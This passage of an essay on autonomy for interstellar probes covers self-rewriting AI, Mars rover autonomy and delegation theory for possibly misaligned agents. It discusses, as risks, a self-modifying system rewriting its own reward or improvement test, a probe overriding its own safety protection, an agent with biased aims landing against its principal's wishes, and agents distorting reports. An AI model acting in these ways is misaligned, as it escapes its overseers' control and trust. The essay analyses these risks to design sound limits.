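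They also show that a small design choice can have a large effect. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, but reached 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model. On Earth, engineers can notice such a problem and change the settings. If a probe showed the same weakness only after it reached Alpha Centauri, a correction from Earth would arrive at least 8.6 years later.

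### Systems that rewrite themselves

Hein and Baxter address the Explorer's limits with a Philosopher that can change its own software. They suggest basing it on the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One part of the machine interacts with the world while another searches for mathematical proofs that a change to its software will increase its expected reward. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds such a proof.

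Hein and Baxter conclude from this that a Philosopher would do at least as well as an Explorer. It might do no better, because a Gödel machine that started with the Explorer's software and never found a useful proof would remain an Explorer. Any proof would also depend on the machine's assumptions about its surroundings, and those assumptions are least reliable on an unfamiliar world.

Engineers regularly improve software by trying changes and measuring the results, without first proving that a change is useful. This contradicts Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which plays down the difficulty of finding such proofs on the grounds that humans couldn't do much without them either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the engineers' approach to a self-modifying system in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system tests each rewrite on programming tasks because they consider it impossible in practice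 to prove that most changes are beneficial.

The Darwin Gödel Machine began as a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Over 80 rounds it produced new versions of itself and kept an archive of those that could still edit code. Its score on a set of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model was frozen throughout, and the system could not alter the procedure for choosing which version to modify next.

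This method needs a test with known answers, such as a programming benchmark. Nobody can supply the right answers about moving patches on an alien moon. The probe could test new software on its own records, but it may have seen the patches only twice.

Carrasco and colleagues' experiment shows why a small number of trials is risky. In the scenario with the blocking guard, the playbook improved greatly at its third revision, then got worse. The next two revisions let the guard come within about 13 and 12 metres on average, compared with 31 for the third. The system could identify the best version because it could fly the whole encounter repeatedly, whereas a probe at another star may get only one attempt.

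A method-revising system may also change what it counts as an improvement. A Gödel machine can rewrite even the function that defines its reward, and Hein and Baxter call it an open question how anyone could then make sure it avoids harmful actions. A principal that wants a method-revising system therefore has to prevent the system from rewriting its own goals and its test of improvement. Otherwise it may become a goal-setting system without anyone having authorised the change.

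### Combining rules with learning

Ellery has proposed a different way to get adaptability without giving up control. He starts from a conflict between two kinds of AI, according to Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?*, which summarises his paper in *Progress in Aerospace Sciences*. Symbolic AI applies explicit logical rules, so people can follow its steps and predict its conclusions, but it fails when a situation doesn't fit the rules. Neural networks can learn and adapt, but their knowledge is spread over a huge number of weights, so even their builders have trouble explaining a particular decision.

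In *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Approaches to Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Missions*, Ellery expects the crossing to take 50 to 100 years and thinks mostly pre-programmed methods would be good enough for it. But he argues that exploring a planet at the destination without help would take near-human ability. Neural networks would need large amounts of training data, which will be scarce there, and he doesn't expect training on solar system missions to carry over.

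His remedy is to combine the two kinds. In one method he favours, engineers translate logical rules into the starting weights of a neural network. They add weak random connections so the network can learn what the rules leave out. After training the network on new data, they extract the revised rules in a form people can read. For instance, a probe could start with what geologists know about frost and dust and adjust it after studying the moon.

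This method guides later learning but does not guarantee the result, because training can change the same weights that hold the original rules. Ellery's slides therefore go too far in saying that it keeps later learning within boundaries and so "ensures its future behaviour". The method seems well suited to knowledge that should change, such as how to recognise frost. For a ban on landing, a principal would want a separate mechanism that learning cannot alter.

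Ellery doubts that AI is ready for most interstellar missions. He thinks it could plausibly manage a flyby, but finds it unclear whether it could search for life on a planet. In his journal paper, he concludes that without further advances, success is unlikely for anything "beyond a rapid flyby", and he assumes that the flyby would need no self-repair.

His claim that artificial neural networks need large datasets and cannot learn from single examples is weaker now that some language models can work out an unfamiliar game as they play it. According to Universe Today, his paper is mainly about other kinds of neural network. His concern about opacity still applies to language models, and skill at puzzles doesn't show that a machine could manufacture a replacement engine part.

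In 2026, advocates of using language models to operate probes made a more optimistic case. They argue that a controller trained in a simulator tends to learn that simulator's quirks, whereas a general-purpose model brings broad knowledge to situations nobody simulated. They would also send many cheap probes and accept more risk for each one. *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control* describes a model that writes out reasons for its control decisions, which may make it less opaque. People can review these reasons, but the network may not have acted on them.

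Ellery agrees that sending millions of tiny, inexpensive craft makes sense today, although his own work assumes a single costly one. Sending many probes protects a mission against random failures, such as a dust grain hitting one of them. It protects less well if every probe carries the same model, because they would all share its blind spots. The remaining probes also cannot undo the damage if one lander contaminates a world that has life.

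The two approaches may be converging. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The network produced these rules itself, whereas in Ellery's method engineers put the rules into the network. A probe could send such rules home even over a very slow link, since a 2,000-character page would take less than two minutes to send at Voyager 1's 160 bits per second. The principal would receive them 4.3 years later and could then see how the probe had modeled the moon.

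### Adaptability against predictability

The main argument for a fixed program is that its makers know what it will do. They can read the code and run each branch before launch, and if something goes wrong, they can work out which instruction caused it. But testing is never complete. A program with just 20 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a million combinations. Ellery cites an average of 11 errors per thousand lines of released software, which space agencies reduce to 0.11. At the lower rate, a million lines would still contain about 110 errors. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, can rule out some kinds of error.

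But operators can predict what a fixed program will do without being able to predict the result. Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode as designed, and the orientation it took overheated a battery. The less a destination resembles what the designers expected, the more often a fixed program may fail even though it runs exactly as written.

With a capable adaptive system, the outcome can be easier to predict than the actions. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, but few people could predict its moves. A principal might expect a good planner to get its pictures without knowing which route it will take. This confidence depends on knowing the system's goal and having seen it succeed in similar conditions. A chess program's makers have both, but the makers of an interstellar probe can test it only in simulations and in places closer to Earth.

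Adaptive systems don't always perform better than fixed ones. Carrasco and colleagues compared their evolved playbooks with a fixed rule that simply pursued the target. When the guard switched at random between chasing and defending, the rule scored about five times better. When the guard blocked the way, the rule scored hundreds of times worse because it had no alternative to direct pursuit.

One compromise is to let a system learn without letting it act directly. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a language model designs spacecraft controllers, runs experiments on them and analyses the results, but never flies the vehicle. A language model on board a probe could likewise write a program for observing the moving patches, test it in simulation and pass it to a simpler computer. That computer would run the program only if it met conditions that engineers set before launch.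 The program would be fixed before it controlled anything, although nobody on Earth would have written it.

Testing a program in simulation takes time. A ten-week window allows for that, but a landing may not. The simulation would also depend on the probe's own model of the moon, so if that model were wrong, a bad program could pass every test.

A principal can also choose a different grade for each task. It could use fixed rules for the minimum power reserve and any ban on landing, and a planner for scheduling observations. The probe could revise its image software if it kept the old version and the original pictures so people could check the change. It might also set its own research goals, using only time and fuel that the main survey didn't need. Such a probe could investigate the moving patches in ways nobody had planned and still finish its survey. Even if it became convinced that only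 a landing could explain them, it would have to stay in orbit and send its reasons to Earth.

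## What spacecraft have been allowed to decide

Much of the evidence about what machines can safely decide in space comes from NASA's Perseverance rover, which has been looking for signs of ancient life in and around Jezero Crater on Mars since February 2021. Onboard software now schedules the rover's daily activities, steers it around obstacles and picks some of the targets for its laser instrument. In December 2025, engineers used a language model on Earth to plan two of the rover's drives.

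| System | What it decides | What people decide | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Board Planner | When each activity happens, and when the rover sleeps and heats its parts | Which activities to attempt, their priority and their limits | Over 10% more science |
| AutoNav | The path between waypoints | The waypoints and the areas to avoid | Over 90% of distance, against about 5% for two earlier rovers |
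| AEGIS | Where the laser instrument points | Where the rover goes and when to use AEGIS | Observations straight after a drive |
| Claude, on Earth | A draft of the waypoints | The destination and the final route | Planning time halved, by engineers' estimate |

### The On Board Planner

NASA had already tried onboard planning in 1999, when it tested software called Remote Agent on the probe Deep Space 1. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that an execution problem during the test needed attention from the ground. Until October 2023, every Mars rover still worked from a timetable that people wrote on Earth, with fixed times for waking, heating and each task.

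Planners couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they left wide margins in the timetable. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than planned on average. A rover that finished early stayed awake with nothing to do, and on Perseverance just being awake drains the battery.

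The On Board Planner took over on 5 October 2023. Operators now send a list of up to 100 activities, each with a priority, a period in which it may happen and any conditions, such as waiting until a drive has finished. They also limit how far the battery may run down.

The software takes the activities in order of priority and puts each one in a slot that satisfies all the limits. It never rearranges earlier choices, so it can miss the best schedule, but it needs much less computing power. This matters because the rover's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, a small fraction of the speed of a modern phone.

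A second program then compares the schedule with what is happening. If a drive ends early, it can start the next activity sooner or let the rover sleep. If a motor is colder than expected, it can extend the heating and delay the activity. The planner draws up a new schedule after a large deviation, such as an activity that fails or runs far over its time. In a later talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports that the planner revises the schedule 16 times a day on average.

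Operators control how a failure affects the rest of the day by setting conditions on activities. Suppose one activity requires a successful drive and another requires only that the drive has ended. If the drive fails, the first drops out of the schedule and the second goes ahead. Parjan and Gaines describe tests of such conditions, partly to stop activities from moving to unintended places in the plan.

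This is a planner in the earlier sense, but a narrow one. It can't add an activity to the list or choose a rock to examine more closely.

### How the team checked the planner

Development began in 2016 (Waldram, 2025, *Rollout of the Simple Planner*), seven years before the software ran the rover routinely. Flexible scheduling is hard to test because any change in temperature, battery charge or duration can lead to a different schedule. The team couldn't try every combination, so it tested individual abilities and then adapted hundreds of plans the rover had already carried out on Mars to use as further tests.

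For the first release, the testers checked 154 requirements. They found and resolved 57 anomalies, either by changing the software or by giving operators a rule to follow. Several critical anomalies involved heating, which the planner must arrange before the rover can safely use many of its moving parts.

The team also gave up some performance to keep the software easier to check. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a method for predicting how long each round of scheduling would take, which would have let the planner use its time better. Engineers left the method out because the benefit didn't justify verifying the extra code. They showed by analysis that the scheduler always finishes its calculation.

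Before the switch, the team rehearsed with a nearly identical rover on Earth and ran three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff completed training. The team kept the old timetable method as a fallback, and by September 2025 no fault had forced them to return to it.

They also went back to a fixed timetable once for another reason, from 8 November to 1 December 2023, while the Sun disrupted the link with Mars. NASA therefore withdrew even this narrow discretion during the one period when people couldn't readily step in. The decision may have had little to do with trust, since the planner had been in service for only five weeks and a parked rover has little to reschedule. But it means the planner's good record in those first two years comes almost entirely from times when people on Earth could respond.

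### How much the planner gained

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* estimated, before the software went into use, that the software could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some science campaigns in 25% fewer days. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), published three years after that software went into use, puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also report that the rover now spends significantly less time idle.

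Some of the gain comes from activities that operators mark as optional, which run only if the rover has resources to spare. Chien reported in 2025 that, in an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of these activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the other activities. Chien considers it more valuable that a rover ending the day with more charge needs fewer days to recharge, so it completes its main programme sooner.

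The rover can't repeat the same day under the old method, so any estimate of the gain depends on assumptions about what that method would have achieved. But the software was clearly useful. By 25 September 2025, it had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, in which the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores.

### AutoNav and AEGIS

People choose the waypoints for Perseverance's drives, and the rover's AutoNav system finds a way between them. The rover photographs the ground while moving, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots its course, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). On 11 October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's off-world driving record of 45.16 kilometres. It took about five and a half years to do so, while Opportunity took nearly 15 to set the record.

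JPL's figure of more than 90% is the share of distance on which the rover used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the distance driven up to 11 December 2025 by driving mode. The rover was free to steer around hazards for only 75% of that distance, and it followed the path sent from Earth for another 23%. JPL's figure probably includes drives on which the rover mapped the ground but didn't use the map to choose its route.

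Even in its freest mode, the rover has to stay out of zones that people mark in advance and off slopes steeper than a limit they set. Engineers originally chose a cautious limit of 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. That limit allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor for three years. Then the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and it couldn't use AutoNav at all between 20 March and 24 May 2024.

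Engineers ran simulations, relaxed some limits and rewrote parts of the driving software. The rover later used AutoNav on slopes steeper than 20 degrees. If a limit turned out to be too strict for a probe at Alpha Centauri, the probe would have to follow it for years, unless its mandate allowed it to relax the limit itself.

People have also loosened a safety rule within days. Perseverance measures wheel slip by tracking features on the ground, but in late November 2024 it reached terrain with so few features that the tracking often failed, and two drives ended in faults. For the next drive, on 3 December, planners switched off the usual protection and required the tracking to work only once every 20 metres. They knew the rover could free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance, and the ground had proved firm. A machine could apply the same reasoning, but it would need permission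 to override its own protection, and a principal would have good reason to hesitate to grant it.

AEGIS has the smaller job of analysing wide-angle images on board and selecting targets for SuperCam, an instrument that uses a laser to study the chemistry of rocks. Without it, the rover would have to send images to Earth after a drive and wait for scientists to choose a target. A poor choice by AEGIS wastes an observation but is unlikely to harm the rover, so this is an easy decision to delegate.

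### The drives that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 metres and 246 metres along routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's language model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude did this work on Earth, and the rover received finished commands, as it would from human planners.

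Engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. It then searched orbital images and data on the slope of the ground for boulder fields, sand ripples and other hazards. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in the specialised language JPL uses for its rovers.

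The team ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables for problems such as unexpected positions or hazards. Human drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more finely.

JPL's summary that the AI created a safe route "without the input of human route planners" is a little too strong, because the planners supplied the background knowledge and corrected the result. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) rightly distinguishes these drives, whose routes people could check before sending them, from AEGIS, which selects targets on board.

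Anthropic reports that the engineers expect this method to halve the time they spend planning routes. Two drives, about 1% of the distance the rover has covered, are too few to show how often Claude would make a serious mistake, and they don't show how it would have done without human review. The correction at the sand ripples suggests that a model working alone should at least have every image available to the people it replaces.

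### Language models and spacecraft faults

Putting a language model in charge of handling faults would be a larger step. De Curtò and colleagues, who proposed the Autonomy Necessity Score, tested three models on ten invented fault scenarios. Each model received a description of the fault, the communication delay and the time available, then chose from a fixed list of responses. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 80% of the scenarios, Qwen3 in 60% and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%.

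In one scenario, the clocks in a swarm of small probes had drifted. Llama and Qwen3 both chose to correct them immediately, each with a reported confidence of 92%. The better answer was to tolerate the drift, because the eight-minute correction would have taken more observing time than it was worth.

In general, the models' confidence did not indicate their accuracy. They reported an average confidence of 84% when they were right and 82% when they were wrong. A principal therefore couldn't rely on a rule such as "act alone if you are at least 80% sure".

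Designers can set such a rule without assuming that a model's confidence is accurate. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* describes KnowNo, a method that uses a separate set of example situations to work out which next steps are plausible. If more than one step is plausible, the robot asks for help. But KnowNo's guarantee applies only to situations like the examples, and the method assumes that help is available. At another star, it would be hard to ensure that situations resembled the examples, and help would take years to arrive.

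The test is too small to rank the models or predict how they would perform on a mission. The researchers made 180 requests, but most of these repeated the same ten questions. They built the questions from their own mission studies, so the ten aren't a random sample of spacecraft faults. Even if they were, a score of eight out of ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The researchers plan to use at least 30 scenarios next time and have experts check the answers.

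The design has another weakness that more questions alone wouldn't fix. Always choosing the most cautious option scored 0%, so that option was wrong in every scenario. De Curtò and colleagues take this as evidence that the models add value. It also means the test couldn't show whether a model recognises when it should hold back, which is one of the main things a principal would want to know before giving it discretion.

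The models answered in 1.96 seconds on average, but they ran on a commercial online service, not on a computer built to survive in space. They are also weaker than the best models available in late 2026, so a new test might produce much better scores. The results still show that a model can answer confidently and get a simple trade-off wrong.

### A mission with no commands from Earth

AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, wants to remove people from operations altogether. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that the company's Autonomy-1 mission is due to launch in 2027 and would receive no commands from the ground after separation. The mission had not launched as of September 2026.

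AstroForge presents Autonomy-1 as the first mission to fly without commands from the ground, but Pioneer 4 also did this. Autonomy-1 could still be a first if its software has to adapt to events, which Pioneer 4 could not do. Its value as evidence about long delays will depend partly on whether AstroForge keeps the ability to intervene, because a company that watches its spacecraft and chooses not to send commands can still change its mind if something goes wrong.

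### Limited discretion under frequent review

Perseverance chooses timing, routes and targets, but people set its goals. Its discretion mainly saves time, because few of its choices are urgent. If it meets an unexpected obstacle, it can usually stop and wait for advice. NASA keeps some slower and riskier decisions on Earth. Ono and colleagues note, for example, that engineers there use detailed models to check that the rover's arm won't hit anything before it moves.

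The case for delegating the same choices would be much stronger at Alpha Centauri, where a rover that stopped at an obstacle to request instructions would wait 8.6 years for a reply. Greater distance from Earth doesn't make it harder to choose a path or rearrange a day's work, so the experience on Mars is good evidence that a machine could handle such tasks at Alpha Centauri, at least on terrain its designers understood.

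However, Perseverance has never had to operate for long without new instructions. The team sent it 384 plans over 656 Martian days, an average of one every 1.7 days. At that rate, they would send about 1,800 plans in the time it takes to send a message to Alpha Centauri and get a reply. Each new plan gives people a chance to notice a problem before it grows, and the planner has nothing to schedule once its list runs out.

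Some of those problems come from ageing hardware. One of the rover's extra processors developed at least 46 unreliable bits of memory, which could corrupt the program that works out the rover's position. Engineers noticed tiny differences between results that should have been identical, traced the cause and wrote software to avoid the faulty memory. The rover now also runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two answers agree. A probe at another star could make the same comparison, but it would have to find and fix the cause of any disagreement without help.

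NASA also extended the planner's discretion gradually. It ran the three trials first, then released a version that could save energy, and then one that could use the saved energy for optional activities. If a probe at Alpha Centauri went through the same three stages, and its principal waited for a report and sent a reply at each one, the process would take almost 26 years.

None of this experience tests whether a machine can choose its own goals well. In July 2024, Perseverance drilled a sample called Sapphire Canyon from a rock that may preserve evidence of ancient microbes. The On Board Planner was controlling the rover's schedule that day, but scientists had chosen the rock.

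## Choosing between instruction and discretion

Scientists could choose a rock for Perseverance because the rover's pictures reached them in time. At Alpha Centauri, an AI agent would see a similar rock more than four years before anyone on Earth did. Its principal would have to decide in advance how much to rely on an agent that has more information but may have slightly different goals.

Economists call this the delegation problem. Bengt Holmström set it out in 1977, and *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) restates it and lists applications from tariff limits to government budget rules. In the standard version, the principal can't pay the agent according to the action it chooses. The principal can only fix a set of permitted actions, and the agent picks the one it prefers.

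The agent's *bias* is the distance between its preferences and the principal's. Economists usually take it as given, since employers don't design their employees. The makers of an AI system, however, try to build the right aims into it, as Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* Developers can make mistakes in working out what they want, conveying it to the system, or getting the system to turn it into the right actions, and any uncorrected mistake can leave the agent with a bias.

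### A worked example

Suppose a probe's agent must decide what share of its yearly fuel allowance to spend visiting newly found objects. The right share depends on how much is worth visiting that year and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The agent can see the right share, but the principal can't. The principal's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent slightly overvalues close-up pictures, so it always wants to spend *b* more than the right share, even if that means borrowing from next year's allowance.

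If the principal gives one fixed order, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the agent full discretion, every choice is off by the agent's bias, *b*, and the loss is *b*². When *b* is 0.2, the loss is 0.040, less than half the loss from the fixed order.

The principal can do better still by letting the agent choose freely up to a cap, *c*. The agent then spends what it likes until the right share reaches *c* − *b*, and exactly *c* above that point. The average loss is

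*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³] / 3.

The first part comes from years when the agent stays below the cap, and the second from years when the cap limits it. The total loss is smallest when *c* = 1 − *b*, where it equals *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) gives the same cap and loss for any bias below one half.

With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and the loss is 0.029. When the right share is 0.6 or less, the agent overspends by 0.2, as it would without the cap. When the right share is above 0.6, the agent spends 0.8, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little but right on average. The cap cuts the loss in those years by two thirds.

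The principal could also ask the agent for a report and then make the decision itself. This has limits even with no delay, because an agent that wants to overspend has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal that knows this will discount what it hears. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) sets out the standard solution, in which the principal can believe only coarse statements. With a bias of 0.2, the agent can credibly say only whether the right share is above or below 0.1, and the principal then spends 0.55 or 0.05, respectively.

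| Arrangement | Loss if *b* = 0.1 | Loss if *b* = 0.2 | Loss if *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agent reports, principal decides | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Discretion up to a cap of 1 − *b* | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.075 |

Full discretion becomes worse than the fixed order once the bias exceeds about 0.29. Discretion under the right cap is better than the fixed order until the bias reaches 0.5. At that point the cap is also 0.5 and the agent always spends exactly that much, so the result is the same as ordering it to spend 0.5.

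Other economists have found that much of this holds more generally. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, unlimited delegation is never best. If the agent's bias is small, a cap is best for almost any pattern of circumstances. If the bias is large and high values are rare, the principal may do better to ignore the agent and give one fixed order.

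The poor result from asking the agent depends on the agent distorting its reports. If an AI system wanted to overspend but always reported honestly, a principal with no communication delay could choose perfectly. At Alpha Centauri, an honest report would still arrive too late for that year's decision, but the principal could use it to set a better cap for later years.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

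Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. A manager who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually approve it, because an alternative picked blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. They list urgency as one cause of this, since it leaves the manager little time to investigate.

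In their model, leaving aside the cost of finding things out, the principal can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Here *B* is the value of the principal's favourite project, *E* is the chance that the principal learns enough to pick it, and *e* is the chance that the agent learns enough to propose a project. When the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, the principal gets a fraction *α* of *B* on average.

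Suppose *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.7. A principal on the spot might have an *E* of 0.9 and could then expect about 96% of *B*. For an urgent choice at Alpha Centauri, *E* is zero and the principal can expect 63%. Raising *α* from 0.7 to 0.8 would add about one percentage point for the principal on the spot and nine for the distant one. Improving an agent's aims is therefore worth about ten times as much when the principal can't step in.

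If *E* is zero, the principal gets the same result whether it or the agent holds formal authority, provided it can still approve the agent's proposals. A principal on Earth can't do so in time if the decision window is shorter than the round-trip delay, so a mandate that reserves such a decision for the principal forbids the action in practice.

Arve and Honryo examine a principal that is only sometimes available to talk. They find that the more likely the principal is to be available, the less discretion it should give beforehand. By the same logic, a principal that can never answer urgent questions should give more discretion, all else equal.

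Distance also makes the principal's promises to delegate more credible. Alonso and Matouschek quote a remark that decision rights inside firms are "loaned, not owned", because an owner can always overrule an employee afterwards. Employees who expect this may use their information strategically. A principal 4.3 light years away can't overrule a decision until 8.6 years after the agent makes it, so the agent can rely on its mandate, even if the mandate was a mistake.

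### Orders that go stale

The fuel example says nothing about the age of the principal's information. A simple addition, which is an illustration and not an established result, brings delay in. Suppose the right action drifts at random, so that the variance of its change grows by σ² each year. An order based on information *L* years old then has an average squared error of σ²*L*. The agent sees the current situation, but it has a bias *b* and makes errors of its own with variance *v*. Discretion beats the stale order when

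*b*² + *v* < σ²*L*.

If σ² is 1 and the agent makes no errors, the largest bias the principal should tolerate is the square root of *L*.

| Order | Age of its information | Largest tolerable bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to Mars | 40 minutes | 0.009 |
| Sent to Voyager 1 | 48 hours | 0.07 |
| Sent to Alpha Centauri | 8.6 years | 2.9 |
| Written at launch for a 40-year voyage | 44.3 years | 6.7 |

If the probe's last order is given at launch, the information behind it is about 44 years old on arrival, because the light that astronomers study on launch day left Alpha Centauri 4.3 years earlier and the probe then travels for 40 years. A principal that never updates its orders gives up most of the little influence it has.

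Longer delays strengthen the case for discretion, but less than proportionally. The information behind an order to Alpha Centauri is more than 100,000 times as old as the information behind an order to Mars, but the tolerable bias is only a little over 300 times as large.

The speed of change matters as much as the delay. If σ² were only 0.001, as it might be for choosing the order in which to study a few stars, the tolerable bias at a delay of 8.6 years would fall to 0.09. For patches on a moon that fade within ten weeks, almost any agent would do better than an instruction from Earth. A principal should therefore apply the rule separately to each kind of decision, even on a single probe.

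The rule probably makes discretion look better than it is, because many quantities vary around a stable average instead of drifting further from it. An order based on that average loses no more than the normal variation, however old the order is. In the fuel example, that loss is at most 1/12, and a fully free agent with a bias of 0.3 loses more.

A principal can also send conditional orders, such as "If the dust exceeds this level, turn the antenna forwards." Such an order relies on current measurements even if it was written years earlier. The comparison between discretion and a plain order therefore leaves out a stronger alternative. It also assumes that the agent's bias stays constant, although the bias could grow over a long mission.

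### Where the example misleads

Squared error is a poor measure when a rare mistake could be catastrophic. With the cap in place, the agent in the fuel example is never off by more than 0.2, and it lowers the principal's loss by 0.054 per decision compared with the fixed order. A one in 18,500 chance per decision of the agent doing something that causes a loss of 1,000 on the same scale would cancel that whole gain, and the principal could watch thousands of good decisions without seeing the bad one. The cap would give no protection if it allowed the disastrous act.

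The example also assumes that the principal knows the bias. If the principal sets the cap at 0.8 because it expects a bias of 0.2, but the bias is actually 0.5, its average loss is 0.119, which is more than it would lose with the fixed order. Uncertainty about the direction of the bias is easier to deal with. Adding a floor of 0.2 to the cap of 0.8 keeps the average loss at 0.029 whether the agent wants to spend 0.2 too much or 0.2 too little. The extra limit does not increase the loss because an agent that overspends never wants to go below the floor, and one that underspends never wants to go above the cap.

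Some of the gravest choices are between two actions, so there is no quantity to cap. Xu (2024) studies this kind of choice in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* and finds that delegation helps only if the principal would make the same choice as the agent after seeing the agent's evidence. Suppose a principal would land a probe on a planet only if it were 99.9% certain that nothing lived there, while the agent would accept 95%. If the instruments' most reassuring reading would give 97% certainty, the agent would land after that reading but the principal would not, so the principal should keep the probe in orbit. If the instruments could reach 99.99%, and a worrying reading would keep both of them from landing, the principal could let the agent decide.

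Xu also shows that a better-informed agent can leave the principal worse off. In this example, the agent would stay in orbit, as the principal wants, if its instruments reached only 94%. Improving them to 97% would lead it to land.

Sometimes the principal should remove a middle option. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives the example of a jury that isn't sure about a murder charge and may convict on a lesser charge as a compromise, even if the defendant clearly didn't commit that offence. Judges guard against this by telling jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the offence took place. A mandate could similarly rule out a low pass through a planet's upper atmosphere, which could end in a crash even though it may look like a compromise between landing and staying in orbit.

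The fuel example treats the circumstances as fixed, but an agent's own work may change them. In *Delegation with Endogenous States*, Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon analyse an agent whose hidden effort affects the situation it later responds to. The best limits may then be floors, ceilings or gaps in the permitted range, partly because the principal also uses them to encourage effort. The makers of an AI system may have less need to encourage effort, but they would still have to consider how much power and computing time the system devotes to each survey.

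### When nobody is sure of the agent's aims

Classic delegation models describe an agent whose bias the principal knows. Two papers from 2025 drop that assumption for AI. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, first ask when a principal should be willing to hand over any decision whatever. If principal and agent share the same aims and differ only in their beliefs, the answer is a condition called total trust:

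𝔼ₚ[*X* | 𝔼ₐ(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*.

Here 𝔼ₚ is what the principal expects and 𝔼ₐ is what the agent expects. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal must come to expect at least *t* too. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that the principal always values the agent's decisions if and only if this condition holds.

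The word "every" makes the condition very demanding. If the agent expects a sample to contain at least five grams of ice, the principal must also expect at least five grams, and must defer in the same way on every fuel estimate and forecast. The language models that de Curtò and colleagues tested on spacecraft faults would not qualify, because they were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

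Delegation is harder to justify when the agent's aims may also differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should hand over every decision only if, after learning the agent's beliefs and aims, it would rank the possible actions as the agent does. This condition amounts to near-perfect alignment, which they consider one reason why automating everything could be a mistake even with very capable systems.

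Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The principal only has to expect better results from the agent than from its own choices. In one example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice, the principal, may open it or leave it shut. On her own, she would open it and expect to gain 2. Bob, the agent, knows more than she does because he sees one of the two values that are not in the box. But his own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, at random.

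If Bob shared Alice's aims, letting him decide would raise her average gain to 2.33. Because his aims differ from hers, the average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues report a lower average for Bob because their sum omits two of the successes in their table, but they also conclude that Alice should decide.

Another consideration is an agent's reach, meaning the choices open to it but not to its principal. Reach is a strong reason to delegate at another star, where a principal on Earth can't act within eight years. But it can also do harm, because some of the agent's options may be much worse than any its principal has. For example, an agent at Alpha Centauri could contaminate a planet that has life, which nobody on Earth could do.

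In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider more severe uncertainty about an AI adviser, which may want either to help or to do harm. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, and treating one who doesn't loses 1. With no further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, which scores 0. The designer then gives the AI a new fact about each patient that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%.

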